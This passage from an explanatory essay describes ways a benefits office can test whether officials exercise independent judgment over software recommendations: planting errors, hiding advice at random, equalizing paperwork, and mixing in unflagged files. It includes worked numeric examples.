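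The result also depends on which errors the office plants. An official will easily spot a letter with the wrong name, but may miss a case like Ms Daly's, in which every stated fact is correct but the important one is missing. The best test cases would come from past mistakes that appeals revealed, with the same records available to the official. The office must stop any planted decision before it takes effect, so that nobody loses a benefit because of a test.

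### Hiding recommendations at random

Planted errors show whether people catch mistakes, but not how they would have decided without the software. To find out, an office can hide the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and compare those decisions with the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess include "no recommendation" as an option in such a test, and the Wisconsin bail trial used the same approach.

Suppose the software recommends suspending payment in 400 cases, and the office hides this advice in 200 of them. Officials continue the payments in 80 of the hidden cases but in only 10 of the others. A simple measure of practical independence is the share of disagreement that survives when people see the recommendation:

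surviving disagreement = disagreement rate when shown / disagreement rate when hidden

Here it is 5% divided by 40%, or about one eighth. In Wisconsin, about four fifths of the judge's disagreement with the tool remained. These are net figures, because a recommendation can create disagreement in some people while removing it in others.

Whether it is bad to lose seven eighths of the disagreement depends on who was right. To find out, the office would have to investigate all 400 cases thoroughly. Here are two results it might get:

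| | Software wrong in 30% of cases | Software wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Officials correct, advice hidden | 160 of 200 | 126 of 200 |
| Officials correct, advice shown | 146 of 200 | 188 of 200 |

Officials lose the same amount of independence in both columns, but the advice adds 14 mistakes in the first and prevents 62 in the second. Restoring the officials' disagreement would do harm in the second column.

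The same method can show what discourages officials from rejecting recommendations. The office could randomly divide the cases with visible recommendations between the ordinary rejection form and a process that requires the same paperwork to accept or reject. If disagreement returned when the paperwork was equal, the extra paperwork was suppressing it. If it didn't, the recommendation may be changing what officials believe, or they may fear blame.

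An office could also use the results to choose, for each kind of case, the output that led to the best decisions. When McLaughlin and Spiess applied this method to their hiring experiment, it selected the standard algorithm that made no recommendation for types B and C, although the complementary algorithm had done better overall (81.6% correct against 78.8%). The method assumes that people's response to a recommendation doesn't depend on what other advice the system gives, which may not be true.

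Hiding recommendations takes extra time and can cause mistakes. If judging a case without advice takes twelve extra minutes, hiding the advice in 50 of 1,000 cases adds ten hours of work. If the advice raises accuracy from 90% to 96%, hiding it also leads to about three extra wrong decisions. An office could reduce this harm by having a second person check those 50 cases before the decisions take effect, although that takes more time.

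Even with the recommendation hidden, Marta would know that the software had flagged every file she received. Before reading Ms Daly's file, she might assume that Ms Daly had done something suspicious. Mixing in some unflagged files would weaken that assumption, and with enough of them the office could also estimate how many cases the software misses.
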